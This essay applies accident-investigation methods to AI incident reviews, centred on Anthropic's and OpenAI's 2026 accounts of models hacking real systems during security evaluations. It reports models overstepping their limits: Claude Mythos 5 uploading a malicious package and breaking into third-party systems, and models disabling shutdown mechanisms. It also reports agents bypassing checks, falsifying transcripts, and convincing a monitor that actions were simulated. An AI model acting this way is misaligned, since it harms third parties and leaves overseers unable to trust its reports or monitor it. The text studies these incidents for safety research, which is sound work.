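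### "Would have caught" the activity

OpenAI makes one counterfactual claim about its own safeguards. It now runs automated monitors on its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. OpenAI writes that if the current system had been running, it "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

The claim about the new monitors is an incomplete explanation. OpenAI says that its monitors before the incident did not run on these evaluations and that it had concentrated on internal coding work, but it does not say why. Presumably somebody decided that a hacking test inside a closed environment needed less monitoring than a coding assistant, or the question never came up. The reasons for this would help to explain the late response.

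The claim is more useful as a recommendation, but an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June staff received an alert, traced it correctly and let the run continue. OpenAI's other new rule is therefore at least as important as the monitors. After a severe alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as a false alert when the test itself consists of hacking. It should help that OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

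It is also unclear how far to trust the "would have". For its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour in this incident, but it does not say whether the system it tested includes those improvements. If it does, catching this incident is little evidence that the system would catch the next one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, got a worse result from a similar test. During a security exercise that a configuration error had left open to the real internet, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. One of Anthropic's newer monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

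### Choosing between two versions of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of that incident includes a much fuller account of a staff decision. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included some early "alignment environments", tasks meant to teach a model to respect limits. In one kind, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Training for the second left these out and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions.

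Anthropic released the second version and describes how the choice looked at the time. Staff doubted the quality of the new tasks. They had weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy and almost none that the tasks helped. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and the scores were comparable to those of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Employees found the second version much more usable and expected customers to agree. Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks "a mistake stemming from imperfect information". It no longer thinks the tasks were particularly to blame for the laziness, and it believes omitting them probably made the model less well aligned.

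This is close to what Dekker asks for. Readers learn what the staff knew and what they wanted, and can see why a reasonable person might have made the same choice. They can also see where to press further:

- The second version differed from the first in two ways, so the employees may have liked it for its fewer questions. Did anyone consider keeping the alignment tasks and adding only the penalty?
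- The alignment scores were similar on what Anthropic tested. It had not been closely tracking biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and it had never tested a security exercise with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. Did staff know how little a similar score could tell them?
- Could they have run the later experiments before the release, and what would the delay have cost?

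"Imperfect information" is also only part of the explanation, since every decision rests on it. Anthropic adds that it "won't accept this sort of compromise" with more powerful models. If the choice was a compromise, staff knew they were giving up or risking some alignment for usability. Their priorities therefore shaped the decision too, and better information might not have changed it.

The evidence that the decision was a mistake is fairly good but indirect. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and finished it with more alignment tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model 4.1. But Anthropic had expanded its set of tasks by then, so the result does not show how the rejected version would have scored.

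### Whether a sensible story can always be found

Anthropic's account is persuasive, which is a reason for some caution. Dekker opens the *Epilogue* to the third edition of his handbook by recalling that James Reason once told him he was "trying to crawl into the skull of a dead man". In *Pure reason*, a later tribute to Reason, Dekker calls explaining the actions of people who are no longer around "the ultimate test" of a science of human error.

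At an AI developer, the people involved are usually alive and have left thousands of messages, so Reason's objection has less force. A harder problem is that an investigator who keeps looking until an action seems reasonable will always end up with an account in which it was. *The 'new view' of human error* (Le Coze, 2022) reviews criticisms of Dekker's approach from researchers in several fields, and distinguishes a methodological programme from a formal and a critical one. The problem of convenient accounts concerns the method, so a company could accept everything Dekker says about blame and still doubt a particular reconstruction.

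Dekker's own safeguards are to call every reconstruction tentative and to record each step from data to interpretation so that others can check it. Such a record exposes stories with no evidence behind them, but it is less useful when two stories fit the same evidence, as with the advice of 27 June.

An investigator can choose between these explanations by working out what each implies about records nobody has examined yet. If the on-call staff thought the alert showed the test working normally, they or their colleagues probably closed earlier ExploitGym alerts for the same reason. If they trusted the test environment, their messages that day should mention that it was closed off. If they thought they had no authority to stop the run, they would probably have asked someone who did. Anthropic could likewise publish the test scores and employee comments from before the release, so that outsiders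 could judge whether the regression looked small at the time.

The investigator can also use the substitution test, which Reason took from the psychologist Neil Johnston, and consider whether a peer with the same training and information would have done the same. The peers must not know the outcome, because Fischhoff's students could not set aside an ending they had read. OpenAI could give security staff at other firms the file as it stood on 27 June, with the names changed, mixed in with files on alerts that came to nothing. If most recommended stopping that run, the investigator would need to find out what was different about OpenAI's staff or their situation. If most let it continue, replacing the on-call staff would be unlikely to prevent another breach.

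## Reviewing an incident in which an AI model took the action

Dekker assumes that people mean to do good work. A review can safely start from that assumption about an AI developer's staff, but less safely about a model, because developers shape its aims through training and cannot be sure of the result. The review therefore also has to find out whether the model was trying to do what people wanted.

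The Alignment Forum essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* divides harmful actions into mistakes, where the model did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment, where it knew it was going against the user's intent and went ahead. The remedy depends on which it was. If a model deleted the code that monitors it while only trying to make a program faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would find a way round the filter.

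The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, and the behaviour disappeared once the prompt said that allowing shutdown did. Dekker's habit of asking why an action made sense is therefore useful with models too. But a reviewer cannot stop once the action seems reasonable, because a misaligned model's action may also make sense given its aims.

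### Anthropic's two accounts of the same incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic found that three Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that this led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test.

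Anthropic did not cite Dekker, but its reasoning resembles his. It started from what the models had been told and explained why their actions made sense given that information. It also criticised one model, Claude Mythos 5, writing that the model had "convinced itself" it was in a simulation, and that the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew the main explanation. It now found biased reasoning and recklessness, which it defined as a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It also explained why it had made those claims, which most "should have" statements don't do. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and Anthropic's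 wish to disclose the incidents quickly had limited its analysis. The dates support the point about speed, since staff began the review on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and published six days later.

Haste explains why Anthropic ran no experiments first, but it explains the wording less well, since writing that a model "described" the internet as simulated takes no longer than writing that it "believed" so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, was more careful on 4 August when it disclosed a separate incident involving Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI said it was not yet sure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. AISI may have had more time. But Anthropic had also listed the models' false belief among the ways its incidents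 differed from OpenAI's, so the stronger wording suited the company. An investigator would want to know whether anyone questioned the wording in draft.

### "Should have clearly understood"

In the most serious incident, 15 outside systems installed the malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded to PyPI. Anthropic wrote in September that the model "should have clearly understood" that its actions were outside the exercise and harmful to third parties. Anthropic was judging the model against good practice, because the prompt set no limits on where it could look for the flag. As in a review of a pilot's actions, this sentence is useful only if the evidence that follows explains why the model acted as it did.

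There is good evidence that the model could understand the risk. Early in the run it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", and then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on the plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 per cent of its answers. That figure fell to about 15 per cent by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package.

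Anthropic then showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had received during the incident, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only three cases, which Anthropic gives as 1 per cent of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72 per cent and did not address the question in 27 per cent.

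On its own, this comparison risks judging data out of context, which was Dekker's objection to the Cali investigators' use of cockpit remarks. The copies saw a single output and a question that indicated what to look for. Mythos 5 was in the middle of a long task, in an exercise that really had begun in a simulation, after a prompt that ruled out internet access. Also, one percentage counts answers to a direct question, while the other counts unprompted remarks.

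Anthropic also does not report a baseline for how often fresh copies call simulated outputs real. They might do so often, because designers of security exercises try to make simulated systems look real. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the gap is bias. The 79 per cent result does show that the information was available and that the model could interpret it. To find out why the model read the outputs differently during the incident, Anthropic had to change the context and see what happened.

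### Changing one detail and running the model again

To resample, Anthropic took the transcript up to a chosen point, changed something in it, and ran Mythos 5 from there many times.

| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did in the reruns |
|---|---|
| Added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, just before it committed to the upload | It said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from 11, but still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent, as before. |
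| Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica | It never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. |
| Added a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope, directly before its next action | It stopped in 90 per cent of reruns, compared with none without a reminder. |
| Placed the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40 per cent. |

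These results count against the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it sincerely believed everything was simulated, since signs of a real system changed what it said but did not reduce the attacks. They also count against indifference to real harm, since the plain statement did make a difference. The results fit better with a model that avoids targets it knows to be real but carries on while there is any doubt. In one rerun, Mythos 5 remarked that the package index looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

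"Recklessness" is a reasonable name for this, and the reruns provide evidence for it beyond the incident itself. Without the reruns, the label would only be another description of what the model did.

The searches for a simulated route are harder to interpret. The model may have been trying to avoid harm, to avoid giving up the task, or both.

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. The reminders give some reason to doubt this, because they lost more than half their effect in three turns and this run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. However, Anthropic inserted the reminders when the model was already close to a harmful action, and a rule in the original prompt might have kept it from getting that close. To check, Anthropic would have to rerun the whole exercise with the rule in place.

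Accident investigators can rarely test an explanation like this, since even the simulator pilots in the flight 1549 inquiry knew what would happen. An AI developer can rerun the model on the original transcript without information about how the incident ended, and can repeat the run often enough to compare frequencies.

A rerun still differs from the original event. The added details may look artificial, and in the longer reruns another Claude model wrote the outside systems' responses. The transcript already contains the model's earlier misconduct, which may encourage more of it. Anthropic also used AI graders to classify the results, and has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate. That seems right, and the main findings here are differences of that kind.

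### Similar actions with different explanations

One of the July report's reasons for "cautious optimism" was that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped after identifying its target as a real company. In September Anthropic reran that model from the point where it had stopped, and it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. It might have stopped later in the others, but in July Anthropic had drawn encouragement from what may have been a lucky outcome, which is outcome bias in the model's favour.

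Letting the model end the task made much more difference. When Anthropic changed the instructions to say that the model could end a broken exercise without penalty, the model did so in every rerun within four turns of losing its original target. A fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, suggests the same remedy. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but another configuration error made the command fail. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

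Claude Opus 4.7 had a different reason for going on. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Adding a record that showed a long-established business only reduced the share of reruns in which it acted against the target from 69 to 67 per cent. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the share to 23 per cent, and in those reruns the model mostly read without changing anything. A direct note from the operator cut the share to zero. Making targets look more real would therefore have done little to stop Opus 4.7, while clear statements about permission would have helped a great deal.

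Dekker would also look at what shaped the actions of the person involved, which for a model includes its training. Anthropic found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. But many of its training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that guessed it was in one would usually have been right. In some of those tasks the intended solution was unavailable, and Mythos 5 justified reckless actions on mock websites by saying they were simulated. On one group of such tasks, this happened in about 0.65 per cent of attempts early in training and 0.14 per cent late in training. The fall suggests that training did not simply reward the habit, though it may not have removed it completely. Anthropic's choice to leave out certain alignment tasks probably also contributed to the biased reasoning.

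### How far to trust the model's own account

Interrupting a transcript to question the model at a point before the outcome avoids hindsight, but Anthropic found that the answers depended heavily on the question. Opus 4.7 said it was authorised to access the company's system in 75 per cent of answers. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had no permission.

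Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 per cent when told that its answer was a private note operators would not read. When it acknowledged some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of those cases it then said it was certain that everything was simulated, and in only 7 per cent it stopped or limited its actions.

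These contradictions show that some of the answers were not honest reports of a settled belief, but they don't show which ones. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tools gave some sign that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false text, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

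Anthropic still says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. I think its own findings are a reason to rank them below the reruns, at least for explaining why a model acted. The written reasoning is more useful as a source of explanations to test.

### The October reports

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases that Anthropic considered much less severe than the earlier incidents. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In September, it had thought the earlier behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack. But the detailed cases in the October report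 came from tasks such as web searches and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), so a weaker version of the problem does occur outside security exercises.

According to the same summary, Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish the task as given. The term describes the pattern but does not explain it. Anthropic also suggests that clearer limits in the task might have prevented some of the failures. This is more useful because someone can change those limits and could test the effect by resampling.

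On 23 October Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of the incident that AISI had disclosed in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had left internet access on deliberately, so a configuration error cannot explain the incident this time. AISI examined why the model had pursued an attack on the software supply chain. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better or may have noticed that they were being evaluated.

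Anthropic's September results do not settle this. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took the action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. To separate the explanations, a tester could vary how easy the test is to recognise. If the newer models' advantage shrinks as the test becomes harder to recognise, awareness of being evaluated probably accounts for some of that advantage.

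### Model forensics and the records it needs

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of work "model forensics" and argues that developers should invest more in it. The main difficulty is that many motives can produce the same behaviour, so investigators have to work out what each motive predicts and check. In the essay's worked example, a model called Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a program, but a check blocked the commit because of many existing errors. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors.

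- **If the model was avoiding work**, it should cheat less when there are fewer errors to fix. It did.
- **If it sincerely thought the errors should stay**, it should sometimes recommend leaving them when asked about the situation in the third person. It never did.
- **If it knew the developer would object**, it might choose a narrow review that would miss the workaround. It was no more likely to do so after cheating.

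The researchers concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence that it was misaligned. They added that the third result could be misleading, for instance if the model suspected it was being tested. Asking the model in the third person resembles the substitution test, with a copy of the model as the peer.

Mythos 5 does not fit neatly into the essay's division between mistakes and misalignment. It did not clearly know that it was harming real companies, but it was not clearly unaware that it might be. A review needs to allow for a model that acts while unsure, because the remedy is different. Better information would correct a mistake, but Mythos 5 mostly carried on when it had better information, until that information was conclusive.

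These experiments require good records. According to the essay, developers should keep at least the full transcript and copies of the files the model was working on. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a framework published in August 2025, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan had already proposed that developers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools for investigators. They sort possible causes into features of the system, its context and the agent's cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. Investigators also need to check that the records are accurate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale.

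METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for their investigation, which they call an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents. They also disclose that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. Even an outsider who depends on the company's goodwill is likely to question a convenient explanation sooner than the company does.

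METR has also agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but its findings do not appear to be public yet. A separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is no substitute for that investigation because it relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.
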